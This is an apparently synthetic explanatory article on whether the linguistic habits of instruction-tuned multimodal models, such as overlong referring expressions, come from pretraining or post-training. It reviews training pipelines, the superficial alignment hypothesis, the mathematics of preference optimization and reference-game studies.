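# Pretraining or post-training: where the linguistic behaviour of instruction-tuned multimodal models comes from, and how researchers tell

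## How a multimodal model is trained, and what researchers assume about it

Multimodal models are language models that accept images as well as text and reply in text. Developers train them in several stages, each on different data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Researchers who study how these models use language usually test only the finished model, and they tend to assume that the patterns they find in its language come from pretraining. This may be right, but the later stages also train the model on language, and any of them could produce such patterns.

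A referring expression is a phrase that lets a listener pick out one thing, such as "black dog" or "the red cup on the left". *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that multimodal models produce referring expressions that are far too long. The researchers asked people and models to describe an object marked with a red box in a photograph, precisely enough for someone else to find it. When the object was one of several dogs in a garden, one person wrote "Black dog." One model wrote three sentences, which included advice to look for "a small, solid-colored dog with a sleek coat".

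The models may have learned this habit from web text, which is full of leisurely description, from the image captions in their training data, from the example answers that taught them to be assistants, or from human raters who gave better marks to thorough replies. Any one of these could produce the habit alone, and we can't tell from the reply about the dog which were responsible.

### From raw text to an assistant that sees

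Training starts with text alone. The model works through a very large corpus and adjusts its weights to get better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), the documentation of an open multilingual model, describes the aim modestly as learning which words tend to occur together. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Developers often end pretraining with a phase known as mid-training, which uses selected data that often includes questions with answers and instructions with responses.

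Ordinary pretraining text has changed too. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared text-only models and found that OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 did very well. The paper's likely explanation is that davinci-002 had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning and was the last model trained without synthetic text from earlier language models. If so, newer base models have already been trained on text written by other models, presumably including finished assistants.

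Developers post-train a base model to turn it into an assistant. They usually start with instruction tuning, which is supervised training on requests paired with sample responses that may come from people or another model. The Lucie team released one version tuned only on human-produced instructions and another partly on synthetic instructions from ChatGPT. Many developers then add helpfulness training, which pushes the model towards responses that people or other models rate more highly. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model against a score learned from people's ratings. Another is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it directly on pairs of better and worse responses.

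*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on multimodal models that process images, lists three parts that developers join to build one: a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder, which is pretrained separately, often on images with captions, turns an image into a sequence of vectors. The connector, typically a small network, converts these vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model, known as the backbone, produces all the text.

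The rest of the training can vary widely, as two models show. LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is small and old, but researchers still often study it. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has a much longer training, which the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes phase by phase.

| Stage | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
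| Backbone | Vicuna v1.5, already instruction-tuned | Qwen3 language models |
| Training the connector alone | 558,000 image-text pairs | about 67 billion tokens |
| Training all parts on images and text, before instruction tuning | none | about 2.1 trillion tokens in three phases |
| Visual instruction tuning | 665,000 samples | about 1.2 million samples, a third of them text only |
| Further post-training | none | text-only training on the outputs of stronger models, then reinforcement learning |

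The second and third rows together are image-text pretraining. Visual instruction tuning uses requests about images, and it can set the length of a model's answers fairly directly. Liu and colleagues give the example of InstructBLIP, an earlier model whose training included many visual questions with very short answers. When a user showed it a picture, asked whether the scene was unusual and requested a detailed explanation, it replied "yes". For LLaVA-1.5, they added a line to the short-answer questions asking for a single word or phrase, so that the model could learn when a short answer was wanted.

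In Qwen3-VL, such influences could enter even before training began, when a fine-tuned multimodal model rewrote the web captions to make them fuller and more fluent. The image-text pretraining mixture includes visual questions with answers, human referring expressions from the public RefCOCO collection, and phrases like "the cup to the left of the laptop", with queries generated by templates and language models. In post-training, reward models filtered the example answers for qualities including completeness and helpfulness, and judge models scored the replies during reinforcement learning. Several of these steps could plausibly lengthen the model's descriptions, while the RefCOCO phrases favour shorter ones.

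Other developers use different training pipelines. *LoopVL* (2026) has the full sequence, but its reinforcement learning stage uses only 6 million tokens, compared with nearly 17 billion for instruction tuning. *Mage-VL* (2026) replaced visual instruction tuning with text-only instruction tuning on reasoning problems, then went straight to reinforcement learning with images. This gave a higher average score across 24 image benchmarks than the conventional order. Because tuned models are trained in such different ways, a result about one pipeline may not hold for another.

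### Two meanings of "pretraining"

The people who build multimodal models often use "pretraining" for something other than training on web text, which is what a linguist would probably take it to mean. Liu and colleagues' tables list the 558,000 image-text pairs as LLaVA-1.5's pretraining data. The Qwen report uses "pre-training" for the training on more than two trillion tokens that starts after the Qwen3 language models exist. *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024), a controlled study of design choices, even counts LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples as part of its "pretraining dataset".

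The names for training stages are not yet settled. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) uses "midtraining" for any continued training of a language model on multimodal data. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) use "pretrained" to mean only that a model was trained earlier. They apply it to their starting point, Molmo-7B-D, a finished multimodal model that could already point at objects on request.

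The distinction does not apply to native multimodal models, which have no earlier text-only version to compare with. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal pretraining as training one model from scratch on text and images mixed together. The model still learns to predict only the text, but images are part of the context from the beginning. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) studies how to divide a computing budget in such training.

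A further complication with models that add vision later is that the language backbone has often been instruction-tuned before it is trained on images. The original LLaVA used Vicuna, a version of Meta's Llama model fine-tuned on conversations between users and ChatGPT. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) explains that Vicuna was chosen because it followed instructions best among public checkpoints. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven widely used multimodal models with their underlying language models, five of which were instruction-tuned.

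Liu and colleagues took a LLaVA model that had finished the connector stage but had seen no visual instruction data, and asked it what color a man's shirt was. It answered in a complete sentence. When they asked for a single word or phrase, it answered "Yellow." The captions had trained only the connector, so both the full-sentence answer and the ability to follow the instruction to be brief almost certainly came from Vicuna. We can't tell from this example whether Vicuna learned to answer in full sentences from web text or from ChatGPT's conversations.

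Karamcheti and colleagues built multimodal models on Vicuna and on base Llama 2, holding everything else constant, and the Vicuna-based models were more verbose. LLaVA-1.5 was also long-winded, although Ma and colleagues, who group models by training, note that it had no helpfulness training of its own. ChatGPT did have such training, so the preferences of OpenAI's raters may have reached LLaVA through ChatGPT's answers and then through Vicuna.

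### The assumption and why researchers make it

Researchers assume that regularities in a tuned model's language come from pretraining, not from the tasks on which developers tuned it. This assumption lets them measure a pattern in a finished model's replies and treat the result as a fact about what can be learned from large amounts of ordinary language.

Papers seldom argue for the assumption that a tuned model's linguistic behaviour comes from pretraining. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) comes close, for text-only models. It compares tuned models with their base versions on many tasks and finds that their performance is significantly correlated. It concludes that the content of the pretraining data limits tuned models just as it limits base ones. This is evidence about which tasks a model can solve, but little evidence about how it phrases its answers. The paper also reports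 that the instruction-tuning dataset has an added influence.

"Pretraining" can mean training on web text or on image-caption pairs, so the assumption that long referring expressions come from pretraining can be tested only if the researcher says which one is meant. If they come from web text, a base language model should already favor long descriptions when it continues a passage in which someone identifies an object. If they come from captions, the length should appear only after image-text pretraining.

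Researchers have practical reasons to rely on the assumption anyway. The leading closed models have no public base version, so outsiders cannot test what GPT-4o, for example, was like before post-training. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, in describing its choice of models, that outsiders can reach closed models only through a company's interface and that the weights stay private.

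Base models are also harder to test. A study like Ma and colleagues' relies on the model following an instruction to describe the object in the box so that another person can find it. A base model may instead continue the text with another instruction, a story or a list of boxes. Researchers can address this by showing it several worked examples, but the examples then influence the behaviour under study, since short examples tend to produce short answers. So researchers usually focus on tuned versions even where base versions exist. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, for example, reports on tuned models in the main text and compares them with base models in an appendix.

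These are reasons to test tuned models. They aren't reasons to believe that the results describe pretraining.

### Having a pattern, showing it and using it

Part of the disagreement about origins comes from conflating whether a model can produce or recognize a pattern under some conditions, how often it shows the pattern without being asked, and whether it uses knowledge it has when a task calls for it. A training stage can change any one of these without changing the others.

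Long referring expressions mostly reflect how often a model produces short ones, rather than whether it can. Ma and colleagues' models generally wrote much shorter expressions when the prompt demanded brevity. Wright and Suhr trained Molmo further, with rewards based on where a simulated listener would look after each word. Its average expression fell from 15.4 words to 4.0, and human listeners found the right object slightly more often (80.0%, up from 75.2%). Molmo could probably produce short noun phrases before this training.

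Text-only models provide a cleaner example of a model having an ability that its outputs don't show. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether a model's repeated answers follow a stated probability distribution, much like asking for a series of fair coin flips. The score is total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. In all three model families, the tuned version was further off than its base version, by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. The base models were poor samplers too, so tuning made an existing weakness worse. A Qwen model with trillions of extra tokens of ordinary pretraining did not get worse, which suggests that instruction tuning is the cause. A researcher who looked only at the tuned models' samples would underestimate their ability to describe distributions.

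Frequency can also mislead in the other direction. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measured how much text-only models repeat the previous speaker's sentence structures, using eight pairs of base and tuned versions. The tuned versions repeated more in total, but they also overlapped more with unrelated sentences, because their replies contained more structure that could match. When the amount of structure was held constant, the base models were more likely to reuse the structures they had just read.

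The evidence on how models use knowledge in a task comes from multimodal models themselves. Qin and colleagues gave models text-only questions that depend on category knowledge, such as knowing that a dog is an animal. Most of the multimodal models did better than their language-model backbones. But when the researchers asked directly whether one thing was a kind of another, most of the multimodal models scored about the same as their backbones. Training on images seems to have helped the models apply knowledge they already had.

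### What a stage contributes

To say that a habit "comes from" a stage is to make a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, put this formally. Take a measure of behavior, say the probability of a certain reply. The effect of a stage S on the final model is

effect of S = behavior of the actual final model − behavior of the final model had the updates in S never happened.

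In the second case, the other stages still run on the same data, but they start from different weights and so produce a different model.

**A stage's contribution is the change in behavior when that stage is replaced by a different version of itself and everything else is held fixed.** This definition is more useful than one based on leaving the stage out, which works well enough for a late stage but makes little sense for text pretraining, since a model without it would produce no language to measure. For example, a researcher might replace detailed captions with terse ones, or Vicuna with base Llama 2 as Karamcheti and colleagues did. The contribution is then always relative to the replacement, so the claim that "instruction tuning added ten words" is incomplete unless the researcher says which other instruction tuning was used for comparison.

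Contributions in this sense need not add up to the whole. Suppose a model writes long referring expressions only if it has both learned to recognise coats and postures from detailed captions and been rewarded by raters for mentioning them. Replacing either the captions or the raters then removes the behaviour, so each stage is credited with all of it, and the contributions add up to twice the total. If either influence would have been enough alone, replacing just one changes nothing, so both contributions are zero. In both cases, the question of what percentage of the length is due to pretraining has no answer.

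Zhang and colleagues add up the effects of the individual update steps within a stage. They can do so because they use a first-order approximation, which avoids retraining the model but ignores how one step changes the effect of another. Those are the interactions that matter in the two cases above.

Interactions of this sort turn up in real multimodal training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, trained more than 150 multimodal models on 34 backbones with one recipe and fitted an equation to their benchmark accuracy P:

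P = A·S + (B₀ − Bₘ·S)·ln D + P₀

S is the backbone's ability on text benchmarks, D is the amount of multimodal training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. Because S also appears inside the bracket that multiplies ln D, the benefit of more image-text data depends on the backbone, and stronger backbones gain less. At the start, base backbones transferred less than tuned ones, but they gained more from the data. These results are accuracy scores, and nobody has fitted such an equation to the length of a referring expression.

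A later training stage can even remove abilities that a model gained in an earlier one. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that after visual instruction tuning on common datasets, multimodal models often no longer followed instructions that their backbones had followed. Models whose tuning data specified the desired output format did better. The effect of visual instruction tuning on instruction following therefore depends on what the backbone could already do and on which visual instruction data the developers chose.

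## The theoretical case that tuning only brings out what pretraining learned

The usual argument for crediting pretraining is that later stages use too little data to teach a model much. By the time instruction tuning starts, the model has already been trained on samples of nearly every way people write, so tuning only has to select among them.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis and gave it its best-known test. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, while alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". For example, a pretrained model can already write like an encyclopedia, a forum joker or a patient expert, and tuning makes it write like the expert.

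If tuning only brings out what pretraining learned, a few examples should be enough to tune a model. Zhou and colleagues built LIMA by tuning a base LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 requests and responses, without any helpfulness training. Most of the responses came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. People then compared LIMA's replies to 300 new requests with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model with helpfulness training, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA's replies to those of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

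The experiment shows that 1,000 examples can produce an assistant people like, but it doesn't rule out that a million examples, or helpfulness training, would teach the model more.

The hypothesis is also an odd one to rely on when studying how models phrase things, because it attributes knowledge to pretraining and style to tuning, and the length of a referring expression is mostly a matter of style. Zhou and colleagues controlled the style of their examples tightly. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or written in the first person, and they wrote their own answers in a uniform tone, often opening with an acknowledgment of the question. When they tuned a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers with and without such filters, ChatGPT rated the filtered version half a point more helpful on a six-point scale. Anyone who found LIMA long-winded would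 therefore have to consider the 1,200-character minimum as a cause before the pretraining data.

### What later work has kept of it

Two text-only studies from 2024 reached different conclusions. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* reports that instruction tuning failed to add knowledge or skills. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, models learned little beyond how to open a reply and which stylistic words to use. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* compared tuning on 1,000 LIMA examples with tuning on 1,000 examples from a single task, such as school mathematics. The task examples produced much better solutions, yet GPT-4o, used as a judge, preferred the LIMA-style answers to the mathematics questions, although many of them were wrong. So tuning can improve competence as well as style, and a preference test like the one in *LIMA*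 can fail to detect the gain in competence.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure the superficial part of alignment by isolating shallow changes to the final choice of each token. These changes accounted for a significant portion of it, particularly in safety and detoxification, but not all. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

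Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined "superficial". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring it by the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score. The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or extra weights, but the model's own weights do not count towards its length. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, given a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones. One program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a short paragraph, raised a large base model's accuracy on school mathematics from under 30% to 72.2%.

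Getting the most out of a base model took a much larger program. Before post-training, the accuracy of SmolLM3, a small open model, leveled off only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, and its best score was 58.4%. After post-training, its best score rose to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible, and post-training makes it reachable with a much shorter program. Some of the gain may have come from training data for this mathematics test, which the developers had included in post-training.

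Their definition answers critics who had shown that performance keeps improving with more tuning data, because it makes the target score part of the hypothesis. This makes the hypothesis easier to measure, but it is also harder to refute because the definition gives no program length at which tuning stops being superficial.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared the answers of six text-only base models and their post-trained versions with the results of linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states. The probes could distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI, but the models' answers were poor, and post-training made them worse on average. With negated statements, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, but post-training corrected their answers.

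In both cases the information was already there, and post-training changed how the model used it. Laubrock considers this largely consistent with the hypothesis as far as the representation of the text goes. He also found that a small addition to the tuning data, 2,000 correctly labeled news texts, improved a model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgments of chat messages.

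The evidence therefore supports the moderate form of the hypothesis fairly well: pretraining supplies most of what a tuned model knows, and tuning strongly affects how the model uses that knowledge. The strong form, in which tuning teaches only format, looks wrong. All of this evidence comes from text-only models. *YUBI-STAG* (2026), a paper on robot models that turn images and instructions into actions, also calls the strong form contested, but it cites only studies of language models for this.

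### Tuned models and prompted base models

*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* approaches the question through what models fail at. The researchers tuned text-only Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, along with Mistral 7B, on instructions drawn from 37 tasks. Counting all the variants, they tuned 90 models. They then gave 21 tasks to the tuned models without examples, and to the base models with worked examples in the prompt. These are four of the results for the larger Llama-2, as percentages:

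| Task | In the tuning data? | Chance | Base model with examples | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | yes | 33 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | yes | 50 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | no | 33 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | no | 14 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

On tasks missing from the tuning data, the two models succeeded and failed together. Both also dropped to about chance on SocialIQA when the researchers put the instructions into Scottish Gaelic. On SNLI, however, tuning raised accuracy from near chance to above 80%, which a few examples in a prompt could not do.

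Across the 21 tasks, the study's published scores give a rank correlation between tuned and prompted base models of about 0.68 for the larger Llama-2, 0.70 for the smaller one and 0.55 for Mistral. These correlations are weak evidence that tuned models inherit their limits from their own base models, because the larger tuned Llama-2 also has a correlation of about 0.65 with the prompted base version of Mistral, a different company's model. Much of the correlation must therefore come from some tasks being hard for every model, and from the study scoring tasks in different ways. All the models score low on translation, for instance. The matching failures on unfamiliar tasks are better evidence, although only six tasks fall outside every group in the tuning data.

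The tuned Mistral model also tended to print all the answer options and mark its choice with an emoji, which made its answers hard to score. The researchers treated this as a nuisance, but it would have been the main finding in a study of how tuned models use language.

### What helpfulness training does to probabilities

For helpfulness training there is a more exact version of the argument. Developers often reward the model for good replies while penalizing it for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. For a given request, training then looks for the reply probabilities π that maximize

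Σ π(y|x) · r(x,y) − β · Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the request, including any image, and y is a possible reply. Both sums run over all possible replies. π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving reply y, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability of giving it, and r(x,y) is the reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different. The positive number β sets the size of the penalty for that divergence.

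Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best possible solution in a few steps. Start with a candidate:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the candidate:

r(x,y) = β · log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Now put this expression in place of the reward in the original objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

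β · log Z(x) − β · Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π\*(y|x)]

Training cannot change Z(x), which depends only on the reference model, the reward and β. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so π\* is the optimum. **The ideal model's probability for a reply is proportional to reference(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β).** *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula in a different way and describes it as tilting the original model exponentially by the reward.

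DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. It assumes that the chance that people prefer one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels Z(x), so developers can train the model's own probabilities directly on people's choices.

Under the formula, a reply with zero probability in the reference model still has zero probability at the optimum, which seems to favor the pretraining view. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the counterpart, that if the reference gives every option some probability, so does the optimum. But language models normally give at least a tiny probability to any string of words, so almost everything counts as already present, and what matters in practice is how much tuning changes the probabilities.

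### How a small preference becomes a habit

In an invented example, a reference model hedges in 10% of its replies when asked what is in a photograph, using phrases like "this appears to be a dog". The reward is 1 point higher for a hedged reply than for an unhedged one, all else being equal, and β is 0.5.

- The starting odds of hedging are 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11.
- The reward multiplies these odds by exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.39.
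- The new odds are about 0.82, which is a probability of 0.82/1.82, or about 0.45.

The model now hedges in nearly half of its replies instead of a tenth. Nothing new has appeared, and the hedged replies even keep the same proportions among themselves. Still, anyone talking to the model would notice the change. (The numbers are made up, but researchers have measured a rise in hedging after DPO.)

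With a weaker penalty, such as β = 0.1, the same one-point advantage would multiply the odds by about 22,000. A phrasing that the reference model used once in 10,000 replies would then appear in about 69% of the tuned model's replies. A researcher who sampled a few hundred replies from the reference model would probably never have seen it.

So "training brought out the hedging" and "training caused the hedging" can both be true. If the developers had used a reward that didn't depend on hedging, the model would have stayed at 10%, so by the replacement test helpfulness training contributed 35 percentage points. If they had kept the reward but started from a reference model that hedged only 1% of the time, the result would have been about 7%, so by the same test the reference model contributed 38 points. The two contributions add up to 73 points, which is more than the model's entire 45% hedging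 rate.

They do add up if behavior is measured by the logarithm of the odds. In this example, the final log-odds equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. Log-odds would be a sensible scale for experiments on this kind of training.

### Where the formula stops applying

The mathematics applies to multimodal models too, because it is the same whether or not the request includes an image. Its assumptions often fail, though. The most important failure for questions about pretraining is that the reference model is usually not the base model. In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, it is the model after instruction tuning, and when no such model is available, they first train one on the preferred replies. Instruction tuning could therefore have produced almost all of the 10% hedging in the example, and the formula would be the same.

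Instruction tuning has no comparable penalty. It pushes the model towards the example responses, and a model that matched them perfectly would write like them regardless of what it had learned from the web. Real tuning stops well short of a perfect match, so pretraining can still affect how the model writes, but we can't work out how much from the formula.

Some reinforcement learning drops the penalty too. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, calls this common practice and says it allows less restricted updates. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found in its tests that the penalty pulled the model back towards the reference and stalled its progress on competition mathematics. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of similar projects, lists several more that left the penalty out, and two that kept it and still reported substantial improvements.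 It also describes experiments where the penalty held back the growth of response length. Most of these recipes are for text-only reasoning, but the finding about length matters for studies of long descriptions. Without the penalty, the objective no longer includes the reference model, and earlier training matters only as a starting point.

Even with the penalty, training may never reach the ideal that the formula describes. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the formula assumes a model flexible enough to take on any set of probabilities. Real models use the same weights for every request, so a reward for thorough explanations could also lengthen referring expressions, even if raters never saw any.

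Training can also get stuck. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a case in which the base model needs at most six tries on average to produce the best reply. But a basic reinforcement learning method drives that reply's probability almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and then takes exponentially long to recover. This happens even with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Someone who tested the stalled model could wrongly conclude that pretraining had never taught it the best reply.

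Huang and colleagues address this by repeatedly replacing the reference with the most recent version of the model. This lets training continue, but each round's penalty applies only to the distance from the previous round. If every round reached its optimum, three rounds of the training in the hedging example would multiply the odds of hedging by e⁶, and the model would hedge about 98% of the time.

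## What studies of finished models can show

Most of what researchers know about how multimodal models use language comes from giving finished models and people the same task and comparing the results. Many of these papers also suggest which part of training is responsible for the results, but that claim is much harder to support because the researchers didn't test earlier versions of the models. All the studies in this section used models that take images as input.

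### Describing one object among several

Researchers often judge models by a standard that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975. Grice proposed that people cooperate in conversation by following maxims. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the listener needs, and no more. A speaker can say "the dog" if there is only one dog in the garden, but has to add something like "black" if there are three. If the speaker also mentions its sleek coat, the listener may look for a second black dog with a scruffy coat.

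A reference game is an experiment in which two players see the same objects or pictures, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker describes it and the listener picks. The researcher can count the words in the description and check whether the listener picked correctly.

Ma and colleagues ran a one-round version with 1,485 pictures. They collected three written and two spoken descriptions of each target from people, and had each model describe it with and without a request to be as concise as possible. Human listeners then saw the picture without the red box and clicked on the object they thought a description meant. When a description worked, they also marked the words that had helped. These are some of the results, in percent:

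| Speaker | Listener found the object | Words that didn't help | Found, when told to be brief | Didn't help, when told to be brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in writing | 89 | 7 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 90 | 52 | 53 |
| XComposer | 52 | 93 | 52 | 80 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 46 | 92 | 33 | 50 |
| MiniCPM-V | 45 | 93 | 46 | 73 |
| CogVLM-Grounding | 27 | 26 | 34 | 30 |

The models' descriptions were longer and worse than people's. They worked fairly well when the target was the only object of its kind in the picture, and listeners using GPT-4o's descriptions found it 83% of the time. That fell to 48% when the picture contained others of the same kind, while people's descriptions worked about equally well in both cases.

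Asking for brief descriptions removed many of the useless words but often removed useful ones too. The share of LLaVA's descriptions that seemed to fit several objects rose from 26% to 57%, so its long descriptions were not simply good short ones with padding added.

Ma and colleagues also made simple pictures of two objects in which the target was smaller and lighter than the other object, was the only square, and was on the left. People became much more likely to mention a feature as the difference in it grew. The three LLaVA models they tested responded far less to such differences and tended to avoid spatial words like "left".

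### Longer is not the same as more specific

Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, separated the length of a description from the amount of information in it, using 5,000 photographs with captions written by people. They had GPT-4o-mini expand one caption of each photograph without adding information. For example, it turned "There are three girls playing a video game together" into a sentence about "a total of three girls who are engaged in the activity of playing". They also had it merge all five human captions of the same photograph into one, which added both length and information.

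To measure specificity, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They scored each description against all 5,000 photographs and recorded the correct one's rank. Its average rank was 26.8 with the original captions, 34.2 with the padded ones and 12.2 with the merged ones. GPT-4o-mini's own descriptions, which were longer still, did best at 7.9. Participants in a 30-person test preferred the merged captions to padded ones of similar length.

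How a model is made to write briefly also affects how specific its descriptions are. When Kapur and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and slightly more specific. A 200-character limit also shortened them, but they were less specific than those written under the first instruction, even after the researchers controlled for length.

This matters for tracing where the behaviour comes from because different training stages could lengthen a description in different ways. Detailed captions would teach a model to add facts, whereas a rater who likes long answers would reward padding as much as facts. Researchers can't separate these two possible effects by counting words alone.

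Specificity also depends on what the listener has to choose between. "A dog leaping on a lawn beside a flower bed" might identify one photograph among thousands and still fit every dog in it. Captions are mostly written to distinguish one image from others, and referring expressions to distinguish one object from others in the same image, so a model could be very good at one when the task requires the other. This is hard to detect with CLIP, partly because CLIP handles spatial relations badly, and people often use these to tell two similar objects apart.

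### Games with the same partner

In a repeated reference game, the same two players describe the same pictures over several rounds. Psychologists have run such games since the 1960s, and people's descriptions reliably get shorter. In an example on a research poster by Hua and Artzi, a player starts with "dirty truck going towards the bridge" and by the fourth round says only "dirty truck".

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested five models of the time as speakers, with four similar pictures, six rounds and GPT-4 as the listener. Given only the rules, none of them became more efficient. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages in later rounds, while LLaVA-1.5 and another open model, IDEFICS, mostly repeated themselves. The researchers then tried increasingly blunt instructions:

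- Told to follow Grice's maxim of quantity, and to consider how the listener's needs might change, GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages, though GPT-4 did so far less than people.
- Told to make their messages shorter every time, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude did, but they kept changing their words. GPT-4 went from "bridge construction" to "overpass work" to "concrete mixer" for the same picture.
- Told also to reuse words from earlier messages, the same three models finally behaved much like people.

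These models are old now, but newer ones behave the same way. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes. Over five rounds, pairs of people went from 20 words per message to 6, while pairs of GPT-5 models went from 58 to 56. The GPT-5 pairs still learned to coordinate, since their accuracy rose from 56% to 99%.

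Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested whether such coordination depends on the partner. They paired one player's words with those of a player from a different game, using rounds about the same figure. With people, this removed most of the overlap in wording. With GPT-5, it made no detectable difference. About 98% of turns contained shared wording whether or not the two models had played together. GPT-5 used about 59 tokens per turn, compared with 7 for people, so two of its descriptions of the same figure could hardly avoid sharing some wording.

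*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of instructions on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, using pictures of baskets. The models stayed wordy when the prompt asked them to be informative but concise. A prompt that told them to keep shortening their descriptions cut the number of words by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 still placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly in the last round. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as the required output format, so the instruction to shorten may not explain the whole reduction.

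These models can produce short, stable expressions, but they do so only when someone explicitly tells them to. Hua and Artzi go further and conclude that the human habit of becoming more efficient "does not arise from current training regimes". According to their poster, they had expected it to because models train on large amounts of human language, in which the habit is common. But a finished model could lack the habit either because pretraining never taught it or because post-training suppressed it.

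One of their side experiments could help decide between these. They gave IDEFICS and LLaVA two transcripts of each of 54 human games, the real one and an altered one in which the speaker repeated the first-round messages to the end. Both models assigned a higher probability to the altered transcript every time. This test doesn't require models to follow instructions, so researchers could also run it on base models. The same is true of Ma and colleagues' test with two objects, which also relied on the probabilities of set phrases, but neither team included a base model.

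In their results, Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-5's style to "pretrained priors", but in their limitations section they suggest that it may come from the way developers optimize instruction-tuned models for success alone. Their experiment is compatible with both explanations. GPT-5 also has a verbosity setting, which was at medium in their experiment, so some of the length of its output may reflect a product decision.

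### Four explanations for long descriptions

Models may describe everything in an image because they were trained on exhaustive captions, most likely ones that a model had rewritten to be fuller, like those in Qwen3-VL's training data. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that people who write captions follow Grice's maxims, and so leave out counts, positions and anything obvious. These omissions could explain why models underuse "left", but they make ordinary human captions an unlikely source of excess length. The caption explanation fits LLaVA-1.5 poorly, because its captions trained only the connector.

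Ma and colleagues note that referring expressions written by language models tend to be full of redundant detail. A model whose instruction data contains example answers of this kind would learn to write the same way.

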